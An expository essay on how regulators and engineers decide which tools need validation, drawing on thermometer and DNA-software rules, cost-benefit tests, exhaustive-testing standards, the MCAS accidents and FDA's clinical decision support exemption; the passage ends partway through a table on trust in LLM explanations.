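# Where to draw the line between simple tools and systems needing validation

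## What validation is and what an exemption decides

Validation means gathering evidence that a tool works well enough for a stated use, in the conditions of that use. Regulators, courts, safety engineers and people who test AI systems require it for some tools and exempt others, so each needs a line between the two groups. Most such lines separate a clinical thermometer from a program that estimates whose DNA is in a mixed sample.

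Nobody asks nurses for a study before they record a temperature, and US regulators have also reduced what they require from manufacturers of some thermometers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists mercury thermometers as exempt from premarket notification, the file a manufacturer otherwise sends to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device, in a rule last amended in 1998. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2025) extended the exemption to ordinary electronic thermometers. The agency had invited comments for 60 days and received none.

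The DNA program is a harder case. When several people have touched a door handle, a swab from it can carry DNA from all of them. Crime laboratories feed measurements of the DNA into probabilistic genotyping software, which weighs the possible ways of sorting the genetic fragments into individual profiles. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the measurements are if a suspect contributed DNA than if the suspect did not. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that laboratories agree on good samples from one person but can produce a wide range of results from the same mixture. Part of the variation comes from the analysts, who usually have to enter the number of contributors.

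DNA analysts also have no true likelihood ratio to check the software's output against, whereas a technician can check a thermometer in a bath of known temperature. A laboratory can instead mix samples from known people, run the software on the mixtures and see whether the ratios point to the right people. Butler and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish reliability without such tests on known samples about as complex as those in casework.

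The thermometer still has to be validated, so its simplicity does not fully explain why the two tools are treated differently. FDA's 2025 order frees the manufacturer from submitting a file but still requires that "appropriate analysis and testing" validate the thermometer's specifications and performance. Someone does this work once per model, with the help of published standards, and the nurse relies on it without repeating it. Validation for DNA mixtures has to match the conditions of use more closely, because the number of contributors and the amount of DNA change from case to case. Anyone reading an exemption should therefore check who it excuses and from what.

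### The terms

Validation is always for an intended use, meaning the task, users and conditions for which someone offers a tool. Verification is narrower because it checks a tool only against its specification, which may itself be wrong for that use. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) makes the same distinction in its international vocabulary of measurement. JCGM's *2.44 verification* requires objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and JCGM's *2.45 validation* adds that those requirements must be adequate for an intended use. The committee's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water. A laboratory may also validate it for human serum, since good results in water do not show how well it works in serum.

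For AI systems, NIST has adopted the definition in ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, which also ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing explains that a software provider can verify a system against a client's specification, but validating it requires knowledge of the use case, the context and what the client's organisation needs. The developer of a large model rarely knows what resellers and end users will do with it, while end users know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight, so neither is well placed to validate it alone. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) still asked the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

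The word "validated" on its own is less informative than it seems. Butler and colleagues describe how auditors of US forensic laboratories go through a list of yes-or-no questions about which validation studies a laboratory has done. The audit doesn't let them assess how reliably the method performed in those studies. Some laboratories provide more information by stating the limits of their validation evidence, such as mixtures of no more than four people or no less than 100 picograms of DNA.

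An exemption is a rule that lets people use a class of tools without validating them. Its threshold is the point on some criterion where the exemption ends. If a company exempts spreadsheets with fewer than 20 formulas, the threshold is 20 formulas. Some rule-makers replace the single threshold with tiers, which are levels of required checking that usually rise with the harm an error could cause.

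### Two mistakes, and the trade between them

A wrong exemption lets through a tool that validation would have shown to be unfit. Needless validation is the opposite mistake, spending more on checking a tool than the checking could save. Regulators worry about both. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), which covers the software that device makers run in their factories, asks for a burden of validation "no more than necessary to address the risk". (FDA has since replaced that text with a version that keeps the risk-based approach.)

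Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. If the company with the spreadsheets raises its threshold from 20 formulas to 100, its staff stop wasting time on many sound spreadsheets, but some faulty ones also go through unchecked. If it lowers the threshold to five, it catches more of the faulty ones but also does many more checks that find nothing. Any threshold will put some spreadsheets on the wrong side, because the number of formulas is only loosely related to whether a spreadsheet is fit for its use. A criterion that sorts fit from unfit tools more accurately can reduce both mistakes at once, so the choice of criterion deserves more attention than the exact position of the threshold.

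The position does imply a trade-off, though, which can be calculated as it is in medicine. Suppose a doctor prescribes statins to every patient whose risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. At exactly 10%, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Out of ten such patients, one would develop the disease and nine would not, so the doctor must value treating the one as much as sparing the nine. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in general, a risk threshold *z* gives each unnecessary treatment a weight of *z*/(1 − *z*) relative to each useful one. By the same arithmetic, an agency that validates every tool with at least a 10% chance of being unfit is, whether or not anyone there chose the ratio, treating one wrong exemption as equal to nine needless validations.

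### The cost test

Underneath the trade is a comparison of costs. Validation is worth doing when

*uses × fall in error rate × harm per error > cost of validation.*

In a hypothetical example, people will use a tool 10,000 times. Without validation it makes 1 error in 1,000 uses, and with the corrections that validation would prompt it makes 1 in 5,000, so validation prevents 8 of 10 errors. Validation costs $20,000, so it breaks even if each error does $2,500 of harm. At $50 of harm per error, it saves only $400 and is a waste of money, while at $50,000 it saves $400,000, twenty times its cost.

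The tool has the same parts and the same error rate in both cases, so an engineer could not tell the two situations apart by examining it. How often people use the tool matters as much as where they use it. At $50 per error, validation would pay for itself only after 500,000 uses. A rule based only on the type of tool therefore leaves out most of what determines whether validation is worthwhile.

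Validation reduces errors only if somebody acts on the result by repairing the tool, restricting its use or discarding it. A study whose result could not change what anyone does is worth nothing, however thorough it is. Because nobody knows the result in advance, the "fall in error rate" in the formula is an expected one, calculated as the chance that validation leads to a change multiplied by the improvement that follows. In the $50,000 example, a one-in-twenty chance of a change is enough to cover the cost.

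Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, applied this calculation to real data. They studied a formula that predicts who will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would aggressively treat anyone whose predicted risk was above 2%, and the alternative was to treat everybody aggressively. In a sample of 500 American patients, using the formula was slightly better, by the equivalent of 2 more correctly treated patients per 1,000 decisions. Because the sample was small, the researchers redrew it at random 10,000 times, and treating everybody was better in 24.1% of the redraws. Averaged over all the redraws, knowing for certain which policy was better would gain the equivalent of half a correctly treated patient per 1,000 decisions.

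A gain of half a patient per 1,000 comes to about 400 patients a year in the United States, where more than 800,000 heart attacks occur annually. A body writing national guidelines would therefore have good reason to pay for a further study. A hospital that sees 200 heart attacks a year would gain only one patient per decade.

The method can also tell a rule-maker how much validation to buy. In their 2025 paper Sadatsafavi and colleagues priced studies of different sizes and found that data on 1,000 patients would be worth 806 correctly treated patients a year nationally, with little more to gain beyond 4,000. (The 806 is higher than the 400 above, which is a ceiling for the earlier calculation, so the two must start from different evidence and do not compare directly.)

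The same reasoning has been applied to choosing between AI models. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) examines 150 tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software work, and counts both the cost of running a model and the payment at stake when it fails. Sending every task to the best single model costs $71,625 in total. Choosing a model for each task, using the quality estimates an operator can observe, saves only about $1,000. The information missing from those estimates would be worth roughly another $35,000, which is the most an operator in that position should pay for better measurement.

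The test assumes that only total expected harm matters, however it is spread, so a single disaster costing $50 million counts the same as a million errors costing $50 each. This assumption is open to dispute, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues say openly that their decision-maker is risk-neutral. Someone who thinks disasters are worse than their average cost should put a higher figure on them before multiplying.

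### Why rule-makers use substitutes

Few rules contain this test, simple as it is, because it requires knowing how often a tool errs in a given use, and nobody knows that until someone has validated the tool in that use. The heart-attack calculation was possible only because the researchers already had results for 500 patients. A rule-maker usually has no such pilot study and has to decide for a whole class of tools at once, including some that nobody has built yet.

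A quick trial does not always get around this, because rare errors take many tests to measure. According to a 2024 article on DNA software quoted by Butler and colleagues, directly checking a likelihood ratio of one billion would take more than a billion tests on people known not to have contributed to the sample, unless the tester uses a statistical shortcut. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives a related result for calibration, the match between an AI model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. It shows that the work needed to check calibration grows without limit as errors become rarer, and summarizes this as "better models are harder to audit". The result does not apply to every kind of error rate, but it means that a good tool can take more work to check than a mediocre one.

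So rule-makers use features that they can observe beforehand. FDA's *Procedures for Class II Device Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (1998) sets out the factors that the agency still used for thermometers in 2025. FDA considers whether a type of device has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, and whether the characteristics it needs in order to work safely are well established. It also considers whether users would notice a dangerous change before it hurt anyone, or whether the change would add little risk. Finally, it considers whether changes would be likely to move the device into a different legal class. Most of these factors are reasons to expect a low error rate, or to expect that somebody will catch the errors in time, but none is itself an error rate.

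Such reasons can hold for most of a class and fail for the rest. FDA left two kinds of thermometer out of its 2025 exemption: fixed infrared units, such as kiosks that photograph a visitor's face, and continuous monitors, such as skin patches and thermometers that patients swallow. FDA said that these include newer technology and may need tests that the recognised standards do not contain. A rule that simply exempted "thermometers" would have covered them too.

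Four substitutes come up often. Complexity is the number of parts, inputs and internal states a tool has, which determines whether anyone could check every case. Opacity is how hard it is to see or follow how a tool reached its output, which affects whether people would notice a wrong one. Familiarity is how long and how widely people have used and accepted a kind of tool. Failure history, if someone has kept it properly, is a failure record, which counts both the tool's failures and the number of times people used it.

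Whoever draws the line can start by asking how well each possible criterion predicts errors in the tools at hand. They then need to consider the harm an error could do, since the same error rate can be trivial in one use and intolerable in another. Only then can they write the rule, in words clear enough that two people working independently would classify the same tool the same way. After that, someone has to classify actual tools under the rule and name the revalidation triggers, which are the changes in a tool or its use that end the exemption or call for fresh validation.

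## Testing whether a tool is simple enough to check completely

Safety engineers call a device simple if tests and analysis can cover everything it can do. A motor control with three switches has eight possible settings, so a technician can try all eight and compare each result with the specification. The technician has then seen every output the logic can give, so nobody has to estimate its error rate, which is usually unknown and therefore an obstacle to the cost test.

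Even a complete check is only verification, and it doesn't cover what happens when a switch wears out. It is still stronger evidence than any sample of tests could be, so it is a natural place to draw a line. But very few digital devices are small enough to check completely.

### How fast the cases multiply

A device with 16 on/off inputs and no memory has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible input combinations. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million tests a second, a computer could test every combination for the device in under a tenth of a second, but would need about 585,000 years for the program.

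Tests on real equipment are much slower. Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software*, tested a pressure sensor similar to those that nuclear plants might install. They ran each test on the sensor's own chip, which took about 0.4 seconds and allowed 210,000 tests a day at best. One function in the sensor converts two 32-bit numbers, the raw pressure and temperature readings, into a pressure in pascals. Valid readings fit into 24 bits each, so a tester who ignored the invalid ones would have 65,536 times fewer cases to cover. That would still be far too many, even with the sensor's calibration constants held fixed:

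| What the tester must cover | Cases | At a million tests a second | At 210,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 on/off inputs | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | 7.5 hours |
| 16 on/off inputs and 16 bits of memory | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 56 years |
| Two 24-bit numbers | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years | 3.7 million years |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years | 240 billion years |

A device with memory can respond differently to the same input at different times, so the tester has to try every input in every internal state. Each bit of memory doubles the number of states. With six bytes of memory, the device with 16 switches would need as many tests as checking every pair of 32-bit numbers.

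Even this count assumes that the tester can put the device directly into any state, for instance through a debugging port. Without such access, the tester has to reach each state by feeding in a sequence of inputs, and 16 switches allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different sequences of four settings. Inputs that vary continuously, such as a voltage, have no finite list of values, so the tester has to choose a step size, and the claim to have tested everything depends on that choice.

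Analysis can reduce the number of test cases. Suppose a chip has two blocks with 16 inputs each. Testing them together takes 4.3 billion cases, but if an engineer can show that neither block affects the other, testing them separately takes only 131,072. Whether a device is simple therefore depends on how its parts are connected as well as how many there are.

### Three definitions of simple

In aviation, the distinction between simple and complex hardware comes from DO-254, a design standard for airborne electronics from 2000. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply the standard to custom chips, meaning programmable logic devices and chips that a manufacturer designs for one application. It classes a chip as simple only if a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure that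 the chip works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. European manufacturers work to the same definition in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

To decide whether a chip is simple, the manufacturer looks at how many functions and interfaces it has, how simple they are, how simply it processes signals and whether its blocks are independent. For digital designs, the FAA adds the number of independent clocks and of state machines, which are circuits that step between a fixed set of states. It sets no numerical limit for any of these, and manufacturers may propose other criteria. They must explain in writing why they classify a chip as simple, and if they can't justify that, the chip is classified as complex. The FAA also warns that an item made entirely of simple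 items may itself be complex. For example, two chips with 16 bits of memory each can have 4.3 billion joint states once they start exchanging signals.

The maker of a complex chip has to follow all of DO-254 and meet a list of further FAA objectives. The maker of a simple chip still has to define its functions, verify all of them, control its versions and check that the finished chip conforms to the design. But this takes much less documentation, and the maker can leave out much of the evidence about how the designers worked, on the grounds that complete evidence about the chip itself makes up for it.

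The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses complete testing for a narrower purpose. Nuclear plants have several copies of their protection systems in case one fails, but if all the copies run the same software, a single hidden defect could disable them together. An applicant normally has to address this risk, for example by adding a backup of a different design or showing that the plant could withstand the failure. Sufficiently thorough testing is one way to drop such a failure from further consideration under *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance to its reviewers.

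The testing must cover "every possible combination of inputs, including every possible sequence of inputs", every path through the logic and every transition between modes of operation. For analog inputs, it must cover the whole operating range and defined conditions above and below it. The tester must check every output against a result set in advance, on a system that accurately represents the one the plant will install. The only exception is for unused inputs that the system can force into a safe state.

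Few digital tools are simple enough to check completely. The NRC writes that digital control systems "cannot be fully tested", apart from a few with relatively simple designs. *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) discusses an earlier version of the criterion, which called for a system "sufficiently simple" to be 100% tested, and reports that the method had never proven practical for a typical device. The criterion's strictness does little harm because applicants can satisfy the NRC in other ways. In a field where complete testing was the only alternative to full validation, almost every digital tool would need validation.

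IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines a low complexity system by a different kind of completeness. Under the definition, reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?*, engineers must know how each component can fail and be able to determine completely how the system would then behave. The example is a set of limit switches that cut the power to a motor, possibly through relays. An engineer can list the ways a relay can fail, such as sticking open or sticking closed, and trace what each would do to the motor. Nobody can be confident that such a list for a microprocessor is complete.

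Omron's *How Does IEC 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* explains that designers of a low-complexity system may skip "certain of the requirements" of IEC 61508 if dependable field experience also supports the system. The standard does not list these requirements, so the designers have to choose which ones to skip and justify the choice. Two competent firms could therefore agree that a system has low complexity and still do quite different amounts of work on it.

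Analog Devices' *Unpacking IEC 61508* describes Type A parts as those with low complexity and good evidence for their claimed failure rates, and all other parts as Type B. The type affects how much redundancy and self-diagnosis a design needs to reach a given safety integrity level, the standard's grade of reliability. With enough redundancy, a Type A part can reach level 3 out of 4 even if none of its failures are safe or detected. A Type B part needs more redundancy, better diagnostics or both to reach that level.

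The standard has these extra demands because engineers do not trust predicted failure rates, which Analog Devices calls "notoriously unreliable". The demands can be lighter where the failures are well understood. exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* explains that they apply to one element at a time, typically a sensor, a controller or a final element such as a valve. A Type A valve therefore keeps its status when a Type B controller operates it. The FAA, by contrast, asks whether the combination has become complex. The engineer who wrote the Analog Devices article says of the various attempts to define low and high complexity, "I have never found a definition I agree with".

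### Ordinary instruments with software inside

Pressure gauges, relays and valve positioners used to be mechanical or electrical devices that an engineer could understand from a drawing. Many now contain a microprocessor or a programmed chip. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls them smart devices if they have limited functions and the user can adjust a few settings but cannot add or change functions. They seem like good candidates for an exemption because each does one familiar job and looks much like the device it replaced.

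ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for review in December 2026, classes smart devices as computer-based systems, so an operator who wants to use a smart device for safety has to justify it as one. Unless the justification is robust, ONR generally lets the operator claim no better than about a 30% chance that the system will fail when called upon. The lowest chance of failure ONR currently considers it possible to claim for a single system, with a robust justification, is 1 in 10,000.

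The justification requires the operator to show that the manufacturer developed the device well, and people independent of the supplier to examine the finished product. How much work this takes depends on the device's safety class. In ONR's example, a device in the lowest class might need laboratory and commissioning tests, maintenance records and data on earlier use. The middle class adds analysis of the source code, and the highest adds statistical testing, in which engineers test the device on a large random sample of realistic demands. About 46,000 tests without a failure would support the 1-in-10,000 claim with 99% confidence. That is a tiny fraction of the cases in the table above, but it supports only a limit on how often the device fails in conditions like those sampled.

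An engineer could understand an old relay by opening it, but the maker of a smart relay controls what outsiders can examine. The operator often can't get the source code because the manufacturer regards it as a trade secret. ONR may accept a device in the lowest class without the code if other checks, such as additional testing, make up for the gap.

The FAA lets a manufacturer call a programmable logic chip simple if its design is small enough to verify completely. But ONR tells its inspectors to treat systems built on programmable logic chips like software, because the technology and the design process are similarly complex. ONR's rule is easier to apply, since anyone can find out whether a device contains a programmed chip, but it treats some very small designs like large programs.

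The 2019 sensor tests give some support to ONR's caution. Elks and colleagues examined whether a small set of tests could stand in for a complete one. They relied on earlier evidence that most software failures depend on only a few inputs. In a NASA database, one input was enough to trigger 67% of failures, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. So the researchers picked a few values for each input, many at the extremes of its range, and tested every combination of those values for any two inputs, then any three, and so on up to six. This needs far fewer tests than a complete check. For example, four inputs with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests can include every pair of values.

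One of the functions the researchers tested smooths out noise in the pressure reading with four lines of arithmetic. A set of 48 tests covered every pair of chosen values, and six tests failed. The failures exposed two defects. The function didn't guard against dividing by zero or against numbers too large for the chip to represent. They then tested all 7,776 combinations of six values for five inputs, which produced 1,921 failures but no new defects.

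The function that converts raw readings had a third defect. It calculated a pressure from readings above the valid maximum instead of rejecting them. Tests chosen by a common rule would have missed this. *Minimum Testing Requirements* (Wilcox and Zatloukal, 2024) tells programming students to test every allowed input if a function has 20 or fewer, and adds that inputs the specification disallows need no testing. That is reasonable if something else keeps such inputs out, but in a sensor, a hardware fault could produce them.

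Drone autopilots had used the code for years. The researchers could not say how much harm the defects would do, since that depends on the system around the sensor, and they had not tested the sensor's operating system. Their shortcut assumes that this software fails in the same way as the software in the earlier studies. The shortcut is a good way to find defects, but it does not meet a criterion that requires testing every possible combination.

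### Whether complexity scores find the faulty code

Almost no software is simple enough to check completely, so a rule-maker might prefer to require more checking for code that scores higher on some measure of complexity. The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. For a single function, it is the number of yes-or-no decisions in the code plus one. The sensor's noise filter contains no decisions, so it has the lowest possible score, but it had two of the three defects.

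Larger studies have also found little support for these scores. In a paper published in 2000, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson analyzed two releases of a telecommunications system, with samples of 140 and 246 modules. A small number of modules contained most of the faults, but neither size nor complexity explained which ones. They found no evidence that popular complexity measures predicted well which modules would go wrong, either in testing or in use.

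In 2001, Khaled El Emam and colleagues asked whether such measures had succeeded in other studies only because of size. Longer code tends to be more complicated and has more room for mistakes, so a complexity score could appear to predict faults just because it reflects length. They examined a large telecommunications framework in the programming language C++, measuring how its classes, the units of code in that language, depend on one another. The measures were associated with faults, as in earlier work, but none of them were once the researchers controlled for the size of each class.

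Some evidence, however, suggests that cyclomatic complexity measures more than code length. In 2016, Davy Landman and colleagues reported only a moderate linear correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code in 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. But they did not study faults, so their results cannot show that the additional information helps to find them.

So a threshold on a complexity score is probably little better at separating simple tools from those needing validation than a threshold on size, such as the 20 formulas in the spreadsheet example. Either could help decide which tools to examine first, but a low score does not justify leaving a tool unchecked.

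### When the specification is wrong

Complete testability is a more objective criterion than most, at least for devices with fixed functions. Two engineers who count the inputs and bits of memory in a small chip should get the same answer, without having to judge the manufacturer. But the criterion covers only the device and its specification. The specification may be wrong, and a device that works exactly as specified may still cause harm in a larger system.

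The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which was meant to move part of the tail to push the nose down if the angle between the nose and the oncoming air grew too large during manual flight with the flaps up. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. False readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

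MCAS had a narrow task and few inputs. Testers could have gone through a fine grid of sensor angles and flap positions, compared each response with the specification and found nothing wrong, because MCAS was supposed to bring the nose down when the reading was high. The specification did not require it to check that reading against the other sensor. Tests of the function alone also could not have shown how pilots would cope with it while the same faulty sensor was setting off other cockpit warnings.

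The MCAS accidents raise a question about one of DO-254's concessions for simple devices. They were not a failure of that rule, because DO-254 covers hardware and nobody had classified MCAS as a simple device under it. The FAA expects the maker of a complex chip to check that all the chip's requirements are correct and complete, which DO-254 calls validation. That objective is missing from the list for simple chips, even though how easy a chip is to test has no bearing on whether its designers asked for the right behaviour.

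Safety engineers would reply that hazard analysis should catch this kind of problem, so missing it is not a flaw in the test of simplicity. Before anyone designs the chip, the aircraft maker is supposed to consider what would happen if each function failed, or acted when it should not, and write the requirements accordingly. NRC similarly relies on a high-quality development process and thorough system analysis to correct many of the errors in requirements, and uses testing to find the remaining design defects.

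The reply is sound as long as the other step works. Boeing carried out a hazard assessment of MCAS, which assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests for the assessment had reproduced that movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. The pilots therefore never faced the other alarms that fault would have set off.

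An exemption for simple devices should therefore require a separate check of the requirements and the surrounding system. The NRC sets a similar condition in another exemption, which lets digital systems of the lowest safety significance skip the detailed analysis of shared failures. The applicant must show that the system is not connected to a more important one, and that its failure, including any unwanted action, would not impair a safety function or put the plant in a condition that operators could not reasonably bring under control. By the same standard, a function that could move an airliner's tail would not qualify, however few inputs it had.

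## Asking whether users can check the output themselves

Few digital tools are small enough to test completely, but a tool may still be safe to exempt from validation if its users can catch its mistakes. If a pharmacist's software warns against combining two drugs and cites the study behind the warning, the pharmacist can read the study and decide whether it applies. A doctor who sees only a risk score of 7 out of 10, with no explanation, has to trust it or ignore it.

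A rule that exempts the first program but not the second is based on opacity. It replaces one check of the tool with a check of every output, which can cost just as much. In the earlier example, validating a tool for 10,000 uses cost $20,000. If users instead spent two minutes checking each output, and their time was worth a dollar a minute, the checks would also cost $20,000. Their benefit would depend on how many errors the users caught.

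### Three kinds of opacity

Some tools are opaque because their makers keep the code secret. Several companies that sell software for analysing DNA mixtures have resisted showing their code to defendants. *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers* (DeVito and Jurs, 2025) found only one case, in New Jersey in 2021, in which a US court had ordered disclosure. Courts in New York, California and Pennsylvania had admitted results without disclosure. Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to fix, because an expert can read the code once the company discloses it.

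Other code can be inspected but is too long or complex for the person who needs to check it. Disclosure then helps only if that person has the training and time, or can get help from someone who does. DeVito and Jurs therefore argue that courts should provide criminal defendants with an expert to examine the code.

A tool that learned its behaviour from data can remain opaque even to experts with full access. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers it multiplies by, often billions of them, which an automatic training process sets without recording why. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* likewise distinguishes the problem of secrecy from the problem of deep neural networks' decisions, which can remain even with greater transparency. A commercial language model is usually opaque in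 all three ways, so publishing its code would solve only part of the problem.

Understanding how a method works shows where to expect mistakes. Crime laboratories identify drugs with an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and sorts their fragments by mass. The process is complicated, but chemists can explain every step, which lets them identify a weakness. According to DeVito and Jurs, the instrument cannot distinguish ephedrine from pseudoephedrine because the two contain the same atoms in a different arrangement.

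Some outputs, however, are easy to check without understanding the tool. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, even if the program is secret, complex and learned from data. Opacity matters most when checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it.

### The US exemption for software that advises doctors

Congress created an exemption of this kind in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. It covers some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or advice about patients. Software that qualifies is not legally a medical device, so its maker does not have to show FDA that it works. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the Act's four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

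1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises health professionals on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
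4. It is meant to let those professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The first three criteria depend on the software's inputs, purpose and users, which are fairly easy to establish. The fourth depends on whether doctors can review the basis for the software's output. To meet this criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. Developers may use another approach if it lets doctors review the basis equally well.

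FDA makes the same recommendations whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. It does not ask for the code, and a summary of the general method is enough. Its examples of methods include machine learning, so software that learned from data can qualify for the exemption. The description should also give the results of studies that validated the algorithm. FDA therefore still expects exempt software to be validated, but it leaves doctors to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

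Two of FDA's own examples show how much turns on the fourth criterion. Both programs use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, and both rank treatments by the outcomes in those studies:

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria 1 to 3 | Met | Met |
| Time to review the advice | Enough | Enough |
| Full reports of the studies | Identified for the doctor | Not available |
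| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the drug labels | Shown | Not shown |
| Result | Exempt | Medical device |

Nothing in the examples suggests that the cancer program gives better advice. The maker of the depression program could probably qualify by adding the reports, the matching studies and the warnings, without changing its recommendations. Letting it qualify this way makes sense only if doctors use the extra information to catch bad advice.

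In another of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because its developers do not adequately disclose its inputs, show whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or tell the doctor which variables most influenced a recommendation. The fact that it learned from data is not why it fails.

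FDA published the current interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares it with the 2022 version and describes a wider exemption. In 2022, FDA said that software was a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease. FDA still holds that software giving a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that predicts future heart problems from smoking, blood pressure and similar facts. A program that predicts them for the next 24 hours would still need FDA's review.

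In the new version, FDA also asks for less detail about the algorithm and warns against overloading doctors with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because they thought the 2022 recommendations were nearly impossible to meet, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists how to treat proprietary algorithms and new kinds of evidence among the questions FDA left open.

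FDA used to consider urgent decisions under the third criterion, and Covington notes that critics objected because the Act does not mention urgency there. FDA now considers them under the fourth, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The fourth criterion also matters more when software makes only one recommendation, since the doctor has no alternatives to compare it with.

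The Act's requirement concerns only what the software is meant to enable. FDA says developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the advice, so a program can qualify without anyone measuring how many bad recommendations doctors catch.

### How often people catch the errors

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not point it out. Showing the reasons for a recommendation can help users catch wrong advice but not missed problems, because when the software gives no warning, there are no reasons to check.

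A radiologist reading a mammogram can check a suggested diagnosis against the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions right to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

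These figures compare bad advice with good advice, not with working alone, so part of the gap comes from the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. The product was also imaginary, and it was wrong far more often than a real one should be. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of their classifications wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the image.

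*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on whether transparency helps people catch mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula with either two or eight inputs. Some could see the formula and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

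The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who could see the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it. But for the unusual apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to its mistaken price than people who could not. The effect was small. The reported test statistics imply that seeing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from its price, and about 3% in a repeat with 750 new participants.

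The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from noticing how odd the apartment was. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected it better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price before seeing any predictions. So warning people about unusual cases, or letting them form their own opinion first, may help them catch errors more than transparency does.

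Anyone can judge whether a one-bedroom apartment needs three bathrooms. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily judge the answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI model's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw a different kind of explanation. (The figures for wrong answers below follow from the other two columns.)

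| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
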